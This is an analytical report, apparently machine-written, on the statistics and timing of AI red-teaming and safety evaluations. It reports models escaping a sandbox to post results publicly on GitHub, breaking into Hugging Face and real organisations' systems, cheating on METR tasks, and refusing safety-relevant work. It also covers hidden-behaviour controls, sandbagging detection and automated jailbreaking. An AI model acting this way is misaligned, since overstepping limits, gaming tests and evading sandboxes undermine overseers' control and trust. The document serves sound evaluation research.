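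Anthropic compared Bloom's judging with human scores for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Rank correlation also measures only whether the judge puts transcripts in the same order as people do. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have the same correlation but would miscount the transcripts above a fixed threshold. This level of agreement is good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read first, but not for a release decision that depends on the exact rate of a behaviour.

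### Judge errors, narrow searches and human experts

A judge's mistakes matter more in a loop than in a single test, because every attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a target never does what the attacker wants, and the judge mistakes 1 per cent of failures for successes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 320 attempts is

1 − 0.99³²⁰ ≈ 0.96.

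The evaluator would report that almost every scenario was broken, although none was. In practice the error could be worse, because an attacker that learns from its scores will drift towards attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful.

Kurakin and colleagues avoided most of this risk by having a program check whether the target called the right tool with the right details. Nasr and colleagues read their successful attacks themselves. Neither method works well for a large search over open-ended answers.

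An AI judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. Gautam and colleagues tested their three judges on 1,100 responses that people had already labelled. When the judges used a common set of instructions and called a response harmful, the human labels agreed only about two-thirds of the time on average. Instructions that focused on whether the response gave real help raised this to 91 per cent, although the judges then missed slightly more of the harmful responses. In AgenticRed's human study, the AI judge counted as successes a quarter of the responses that most human raters considered failures, so some of AgenticRed's perfect scores may be slightly inflated.

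Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Two techniques produced 97 per cent of the 258 successful attacks in AutoRISE's Frontier run, so the total greatly overstates how varied the attacks were. Yuan and colleagues found that one technique appeared in all ten generations of a search and another in eight. They suspect the designing model keeps reusing ideas from the research papers in its training data. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against one model, and got more variety by training it against many models with different weaknesses.

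Whether people still outperform automated red-teaming depends on the year and the task. On a selected group of scenarios in 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 participants in their human contest collectively succeeded every time. This result is better evidence of what a crowd can do than of what one expert can do.

By July 2026 automated attacks had overtaken human ones on at least one task. OpenAI recreated scenarios from Gray Swan's second contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human contestants. The contestants had divided their time among 13 anonymous models, so the two efforts were not equal, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

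GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the human attacks from that contest, and GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against it less than 4 per cent of the time. Because the model was trained against GPT-Red, the second result may overstate its robustness to other attackers, and an independently built attacker would be a better test.

Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. In the contest scenarios, people had already chosen the setting, the goal and where the hostile text would go. People also set up GPT-Red's attack on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, giving it a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red achieved all three, including getting an expensive item marked down to 50 cents.

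AgenticRed also depended on people for its starting point. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two human-designed systems it started from, the search stopped improving after its second generation. For a developer with a limited budget, specialists' time is probably best spent inventing new scenarios and starting points, which an automated attacker can then explore in hundreds of variations.

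## What a clean result proves

If a new model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, its developer still cannot conclude that it is safe. A model that complies with one such request in 1,000 would pass the same test about 61 per cent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and goes back to a 1983 article about medical studies in which nothing goes wrong. Kaur's new step is to use it before a test starts, to decide what a clean result would prove.

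### How zero failures change the odds

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe, and each trial has a probability q₁ of eliciting harm, or it is acceptable, and the probability is a lower figure, q₀. An unsafe model gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − q₁, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to an acceptable model. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for zero failures:

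Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

An evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ to get the new odds.

Suppose an unsafe model would comply with 1 in 100 requests and an acceptable one with 1 in 200. After a clean result on the 500 requests, Λ is about 0.08, and someone who started with even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7 per cent. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is about 0.78 and the chance is still 44 per cent. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. The clean result provides 3.6 bits in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

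### How many trials it takes

An evaluator can also ask for the highest harm rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean trials, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.6 per cent. For a service that receives a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 6,000 harmful answers a day. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design genomes, reports a zero in this way. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, and the paper gives the upper bound of 1.03 per cent alongside the zero.

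The same formula gives the number of trials needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5 per cent. False certification means that a model with a given harm rate passes with no failures. Kaur also calculates how many clean trials would reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by a chosen factor, assuming that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | False certification under 5% | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
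|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The chance that a model which passed is unsafe depends on the false-certification rate, the odds that it was unsafe before testing, and how often acceptable models pass. A false-certification rate of 5 per cent therefore does not mean that this chance is 5 per cent. The last column is for a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

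Some real harm rates fall in the lower rows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a test would need about 35,000 realistic turns to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 prompts and an unsafe model fails once in 100,000, the ceiling for a clean result is 0.72 bits, which would lower a 50 per cent probability that the model is unsafe only to 38 per cent. Rescoring the same answers cannot raise the ceiling, but testing for a more common event can. For example, evaluators could count borderline answers as failures, provided that borderline answers really do accompany dangerous ones.

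Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.8. But an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in that test, so both results count in the model's favour. By Kaur's formulas, a clean result outweighs a failure that points towards danger only when the harm rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, while no number of clean trials can prove that it isn't.

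### A campaign counts as one trial

The formula also applies to red-teaming if a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, Λ is 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A 50 per cent probability that the model is unsafe would fall to 10 per cent.

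A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts, and about 440,000 if it fails once in 100,000, again with q₀ at half of q₁. At the prices in the earlier cost example ($1.84 per agent rollout and $80,000 per campaign), those tests would cost about $8,000 and $810,000 to run, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. The campaign would therefore be cheaper only for failures rarer than about 1 in 10,000.

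Kaur chose the figures of 90 and 10 per cent to illustrate the calculation, and they do not describe any real campaign. The comparison also assumes that both methods are used to look for the same kind of unsafe model, one that rarely fails on fixed prompts but usually fails when experts test it.

An expert who sends 100 probes, choosing each one after reading the last answer, has run only one trial. Treating the probes as 100 independent trials at these rates would raise the evidence from 3.17 bits to 317, more certainty than any test could justify. A second trial requires a different team or a fresh automated attacker, starting again without notes from the first. Two clean trials would cut the odds by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729.

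### Attacks that work on every model

A high attack success rate does not make a clean result convincing. If a campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean campaign that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If both rates are 90 per cent, a clean campaign provides no evidence, because a clean result is equally unlikely from either kind of model.

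The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so its experts' success alone hardly separates good safeguards from bad ones. The time they needed is more informative, since it rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next. A one-hour campaign would probably have broken the older models and failed on the newer ones. Organisers who want a clean result to be meaningful should therefore set a time limit in advance at which weak and strong safeguards are likely to give different results.

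A trial also counts only if the model had a real opportunity to fail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused safety-relevant work. If a model refused 40 of 100 such tasks, the evaluator would have 60 useful trials and could rule out only sabotage rates above about 5 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if all 100 were useful.

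### Controls that are known to be unsafe

To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the problem. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they catch the problem. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. A control also exposes broken equipment, because if the sandbox has crashed, no attack will succeed even on the control.

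*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 controls, each a language model trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each control without knowing which behaviour it had, and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool.

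Those rates are well below 90 per cent. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, a clean run would give at most 0.63 bits of evidence with chat alone and 1.25 bits with the best tool. The true value is probably lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues had an answer key to show which guess was right, and a real evaluator with ten suspicions would not.

The rate also depended on how the researchers made the controls. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that learned from example conversations. Developers who test their methods only on models trained on written descriptions would be overconfident in those methods.

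Average detection rates can also mislead when some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Suppose a model has exactly one of these behaviours, and each is equally likely. The average detection rate implies about a 1 per cent chance of five clean runs in a row, but the actual chance is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the behaviour that is harder to find. Repeating the same procedure quickly rules out the failures that are easy to find and then adds little, so a different procedure is often a better use of the money.

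Evaluators also need a figure for q₀, which they get by running the procedure on ordinary models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bloom* for Anthropic's tool for measuring behaviours. They instructed models to show ten quirks, one at a time, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. The tool separated the two for nine quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the instructed one, so there was no difference to detect.

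Changing the testing model can hide a real difference. For one quirk, the gap between the control and the ordinary model was about six points on a ten-point scale with most of the testing models, but only one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations. Evaluators who change their testing model therefore need to run the controls again.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports both rates for a statistical check on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The researchers set the check to flag 10 per cent of 171 genuine models. It then flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging, so a clean result provides about 3.3 bits of evidence, almost the same as in Kaur's illustration. When the sandbagging was uniform across the test, the check flagged only 2 of 11 runs, so a clean result provides only 0.14 bits. The samples are small (the true rate behind 10 out of 11 could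 be as low as 59 per cent), but the contrast shows that a detector's reliability depends on the type of failure.

### Similar prompts are not independent

The sample sizes in the table assume that every prompt is a separate trial. In practice, many test sets contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction for the effective number of trials is

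n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. If the 500 requests come from 20 templates of 25 and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 147 independent trials. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.6 to about 2 per cent. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters.

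Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users experience.

Few benchmarks are designed with these calculations in mind. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling to choose items, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 39 per cent relied at least partly on readily available material.

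### Test prompts and real use

A clean result applies to prompts like those in the test. If real users ask for something different, even a million clean trials may not show how the model will respond. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the harmful requests had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The sets therefore do not resemble ordinary use, but they were never meant to. It matters more whether they resemble what attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

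OpenAI has a better method for estimating how often a model will break the rules in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation, and used software to label the replies that broke the rules. The harassment estimate came from this method. When OpenAI used it to estimate GPT-5.5's rates, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.

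The method gives realistic rates for behaviour that is already fairly common, but it cannot show how users would have reacted to the new model, because the earlier part of each conversation still comes from the old one. The sample excludes conversations with images or audio. It also contains few skilled attackers and nobody using an ability that the old model lacked.

Even a well-matched prompt can become unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested. A control that does not recognise the test would then give too high a value for q₁, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

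### Estimating rare failures with access to the model

Kaur's limits apply to evaluators who can only send prompts and wait for a failure. Two other 2026 analyses use the model's internal workings to look for rare failures directly.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. It tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. Some of these may be mistakes by the AI judge, since one error in 10,000 answers is enough to count a request. But the figure for another model, Olmo 3 7B, was only 17.9 per cent, so judging errors probably do not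 explain most of the increase.

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer the weight

probability in the original model / probability in the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version produces a particular harmful answer once in 10 attempts and the original would produce it once in 10,000, that answer gets a weight of one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights estimates the original model's harm rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

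Kaur says the limits would change if a method's sample size grew more slowly than 1/p as harm became rarer. Angell and colleagues have not shown that their method does this, although its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours. Their method also estimates the risk of one request at a time, and small changes in wording can alter that risk enormously. For one question about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking rewording raised the risk for Qwen2.5 7B from 2 in 10,000 to 45 per cent.

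They therefore use the estimates to forecast the worst case among requests the model has not yet received. The forecasts were accurate in their test, but the test was fairly easy. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so for nearly every "unseen" request, the data used to make the forecast included other rewordings of the same request. A new kind of attack would be much harder to predict.

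*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so its possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of each token is known. The program searches the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Even if the search is incomplete, the total cannot exceed the true harm rate, provided that the classifier deciding what is harmful is right. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the only minimum it could give was zero.

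This method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because unexplored branches might contain more harm. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access to closed models that both methods need.

### One model, two results

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a clean result and a successful attack can both be valid findings. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed attacks on four models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set included a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

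The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the model's launch, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The testers had extensive access, including more information about the system than ordinary users have, and developed some of the attacks within hours.

Grok and Gemini served as positive controls, and their failures show that FAR.AI's procedure catches weak safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result was therefore good evidence that the model did not share their weaknesses. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. For a model that only an adaptive attacker can break, the procedure's q₁ is close to zero, and a clean result has almost no value as evidence. FAR.AI warns that passing does not guarantee security.

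Its judge may also have undercounted successes, since it missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share for every attack, one that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. Hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini passed that threshold, so the misses were probably not spread evenly across attacks, but an attack just above the threshold could easily have gone uncounted.

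*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two stronger models below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a statistical minimum for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. A skilled attacker using other methods might need to spend less.

### Which failures each method can rule out

Benchmarks are better for testing for common, known failures. If a developer worries that its email assistant obeys planted instructions in 1 per cent of messages, 299 varied and realistic messages are enough for a useful answer. A red-teaming campaign would probably find the flaw too, but it would cost more and would not measure how often the assistant fails.

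The best way to test for known but rare failures depends on why they are rare. Some happen by chance, when a model gives a bad answer to an ordinary request. Replaying tens of thousands of real conversations can measure these. Developers, who have the model's weights, can also use methods like Angell and colleagues'. Other failures are rare because they require a skilled attacker. More prompts of the same kind would add little, so a developer should pay for several independent campaigns and measure their success on a control. Until someone has done that, a clean result from a campaign testing for a catastrophic misuse is weak evidence of safety, even if the experts were excellent.

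Nobody can calculate what a clean result proves about failures no one has imagined, because nobody can build a control for them. Red-teaming campaigns are better at finding such failures because testers can follow up on a strange answer, but only what they find counts as evidence. Fixed tests can also reveal surprises if somebody reads the transcripts. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during ordinary capture-the-flag exercises that were not designed to look for this.

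The closest available substitute is to plant failures that the testers do not know about, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their investigator. When they also gave it reports from Petri, Anthropic's exploratory testing tool, it found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. A developer could use planted failures to choose a combination of methods that miss different things, although the result would still depend on how closely the planted failures resembled the ones nobody had thought of.

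## Testing in time for a release decision

Before anyone outside the company uses a frontier model, its developer decides whether to continue training, whether employees may use the model, which safeguards to add, and when to release it. A test result that comes too late for one of these decisions may still be in time for the next.

### The calendar of a frontier model

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Employees often use the model for their own work before the developer settles on a final candidate. The developer then releases it, sometimes to a small group first, and later updates it or connects it to new tools.

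| Stage | What a platform can do | What a campaign can do | What a result can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Run the same tests on every checkpoint | Try to break the containment around the model | The training itself, including whether it continues |
| Internal use | Test the model before more employees get it | Probe the model while few employees have it | Who may use the model, and with what permissions |
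| Final candidate | Compare the model with earlier ones | Attack the finished safeguards | The safeguards, the launch date and the first customers |
| Release | Repeat tests on the live product | Look for attacks that nobody found before launch | Safeguards and access, but not harm already done |
| Later updates | Check that old attacks still fail | Attack the new tool or feature | Whether the update goes ahead |

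A late result can change least for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the value of an early result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August the company concluded, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Such a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after reaching that conclusion. If the result had come just before launch, OpenAI would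 have had to postpone at short notice or release the model with weaker protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach its second-highest level, "High". For models that reach the top level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. A test that first detects a Critical ability in the final candidate is therefore late by OpenAI's own rules.

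### How long testers get

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Later that year, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

NPR reported in September 2026 that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

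These figures do not show a clear trend, because some measure testing time and others measure notice before release. But four business days is short by any published estimate of testing time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute expected even its lightest, fully automated tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting.

SecureBio still produced useful results on Astra, largely because it already had the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the model's scores on several sets of biology questions, agent tasks and a test of whether safeguards refuse the right requests. One answer, on evading biosecurity screening, was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but its experts could not tell whether the method would work in practice. Short testing periods therefore favour reusable tests and leave little time to investigate a worrying answer.

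SecureBio states in each assessment how long it had access to the model and, if that was too short, how this is likely to have affected its judgement of the risk. Other evaluators should do the same, because "no serious problem found" is weaker evidence after four days of access than after 20.

A standard test can also finish on time without producing a usable result. METR (2026) ran its usual software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. It was 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It published its report on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI began a limited release, and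 based its judgement partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

The system under test may change before release. While testing Astra's safeguards, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and it added protections against them. An outside team that finished before such a change would have tested a different product from the one released. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one customers will get. Rerunning a small fixed test on the final version would show whether the earlier results still roughly hold.

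Developers sometimes correct test scores after releasing a model. On 22 September, 19 days after launching Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on the medical test HealthBench because it had configured the test wrongly. The mistake probably did not affect the decision to launch, but the same mistake in a hacking test could have.

When a developer releases a model in stages, test results that arrive too late for the first stage can still inform the wider release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. In the weeks before general release, OpenAI continued testing with outside experts and strengthened the safeguards.

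### Which approach can start sooner

A platform can test a new model for a familiar risk almost immediately, but a test for a new risk has to be written first. OpenAI had to write one after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a hacking test. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a public hacking benchmark, and hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment. A model could reach that flag only by attacking something outside its assignment. With no production safeguards and the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did.

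OpenAI published these results on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the break-in. The tasks and most of the software already existed, so a test written from scratch would probably have taken longer. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two planted targets, so Astra's result of zero is weak evidence about other situations.

A campaign can start on a new risk without waiting for anyone to write tasks or a scoring rule. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's own security experts had the model try to break into a widely used web browser. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The whole test, including this correction, took less than two days of running time.

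That speed depended on having the right people already inside the company. Recruiting outsiders can take much longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded assessors, and the company signed agreements with four organisations 65 days later, on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, planned to place six people there for four months. These assessors get unusually deep access, so the negotiations probably took longer than they would for an ordinary red-teaming contract.

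Standing contracts can remove much of the delay. The four private firms that red-teamed Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and already knew its policies and grading rules. But a returning team may keep testing the same areas, so a developer could keep several firms briefed and under contract, and rotate which of them tests each model.

### Why waiting for cheap tests means learning late

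Developers and governments take a risk if they wait for a difficult test to become cheaper, as Ben Cottier explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the early days of reasoning models. A new ability may first appear only when a model can spend heavily on computing, and the price of the same performance then falls quickly. Cottier gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, and says it is unclear whether such rapid declines will continue.

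If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r) years.

Suppose a model first becomes able to carry out a certain kind of break-in when each attempt costs $10,000, and an evaluator waits to test for it until an attempt costs $100. If prices fall at Cottier's slowest rate, the wait is about 25 months, and at his fastest it is eight. Twenty attempts would then cost $2,000 instead of $200,000. But criminals would also pay $100 per attempt by then, so the evaluator would learn about the ability only when almost anyone could afford to use it. Testing at the start would cost $198,000 more but give about eight to 25 months of warning.

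The slower end of the range seems more realistic for planning, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year. Besides price, a company's safeguards on a model and limits on who may use it can hinder misuse. Both points lengthen the warning period, but they don't make waiting a better idea, because defenders can use that time to fix software and build safeguards.

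Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. An evaluator who cannot afford that could still run a few tasks with a very large token budget, which might at least show that a model has the ability being tested.

### Light tests first, deeper tests where needed

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by INESIA, France's national AI evaluation institute, for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or experts. INESIA advises them to establish first what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests, investigate further where these find a signal, and state the limits of what they did.

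The first step can save the most work. If a developer would add the same safeguards against hacking whether its model solved 30 or 60 per cent of 500 tasks, measuring the score more precisely wastes money and time that would be better spent attacking those safeguards.

OpenAI tested its GPT-6 models in stages. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the biology tests for the High level, so OpenAI did not run the separate tests for the Critical level on it. This shortcut is sensible if models that do worse on the High tests also do worse on the Critical tests. Otherwise, OpenAI could clear a model that the Critical tests would have flagged.

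The AI Security Institute described a similar system of three tiers in 2024, and called it an open question how often the lighter tiers miss something. The answer matters a great deal, because nobody runs the deeper test after a miss. If β₁ is the share of real problems that the light test misses, and β₂ is the share that the deeper test misses among those it receives, the share that the whole process finds is

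(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂).

Suppose a developer wants to check 40 areas of risk, and its new model has a serious problem in four of them. A light test costs $5,000 per area. As in the earlier example, a campaign costs $80,000. It takes two weeks and finds 90 per cent of the problems it looks for. The developer can hire three teams at a time. The table compares testing everything in depth with two versions of the light test, one with a high threshold for flagging a problem and one with a low threshold.

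| | Campaigns everywhere | Strict light test first | Sensitive light test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems the light test misses | None, as there is no light test | 25% | 5% |
| False alarms in areas without a problem | None, as there is no light test | 10% | 40% |
| Average number of campaigns | 40 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Average number of the four problems found | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Total cost | $3.2 million | $728,000 | $1.66 million |
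| Campaign time with three teams | 27 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |

Testing everything in depth would take half a year, too late for a launch next month. Using the strict light test first cuts the work to about four weeks but finds only two-thirds of the problems. Better experts would hardly help, since even perfect campaigns would find only three of the four problems. Improving the light test helps more, but the more sensitive version in the table also raises more false alarms, and following them up adds eight weeks.

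An area that passes the strict light test still has about a 3 per cent chance of a serious problem, compared with 10 per cent before testing. That risk may be acceptable if the problem is rude answers, but hardly if it is help with biological weapons. The developer could therefore use a sensitive threshold for the few areas where a miss would be catastrophic and a strict one elsewhere.

Choosing these thresholds well requires an estimate of β₁. To get one, evaluators can run the light tests on older models that a full campaign has already shown to have dangerous abilities, using them as positive controls. Tight token budgets will tend to raise β₁.

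β₁ is 100 per cent for a risk that no light test covers. The developer in the example should therefore spend part of its savings on at least one campaign that doesn't need a signal to start and has no fixed list of areas to check.

### Testing before employees use a model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two serious incidents within two days. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that both involved internal models the public had never had access to. One was the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the other, in which a model built to work alone for long periods was supposed to post its results only on the company's Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub.

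Earlier models had usually given up when the sandbox blocked them, and OpenAI's existing tests missed the new model's persistence. OpenAI noticed it only because a few employees were using the model under supervision. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access.

Outside evaluators could not have prevented either incident by testing a final candidate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, evaluators often got only that version, shortly before release. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that developers should ideally assess some risks before or during training.

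OpenAI has since added formal checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, the model works in a sandbox with no live internet connection. During internal use, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour and on live monitoring. Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before employees could use it, and access was restricted at first.

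These reviews happen at set times, but the model keeps changing between them. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every week for four months. Running a red-teaming campaign on each of the 17 checkpoints, at $80,000 per campaign, would cost almost $1.4 million. Each campaign takes two weeks, so the developer would already have replaced the model by the time the report was ready. Automated tests can run overnight on every checkpoint, so they suit the earlier stages better.

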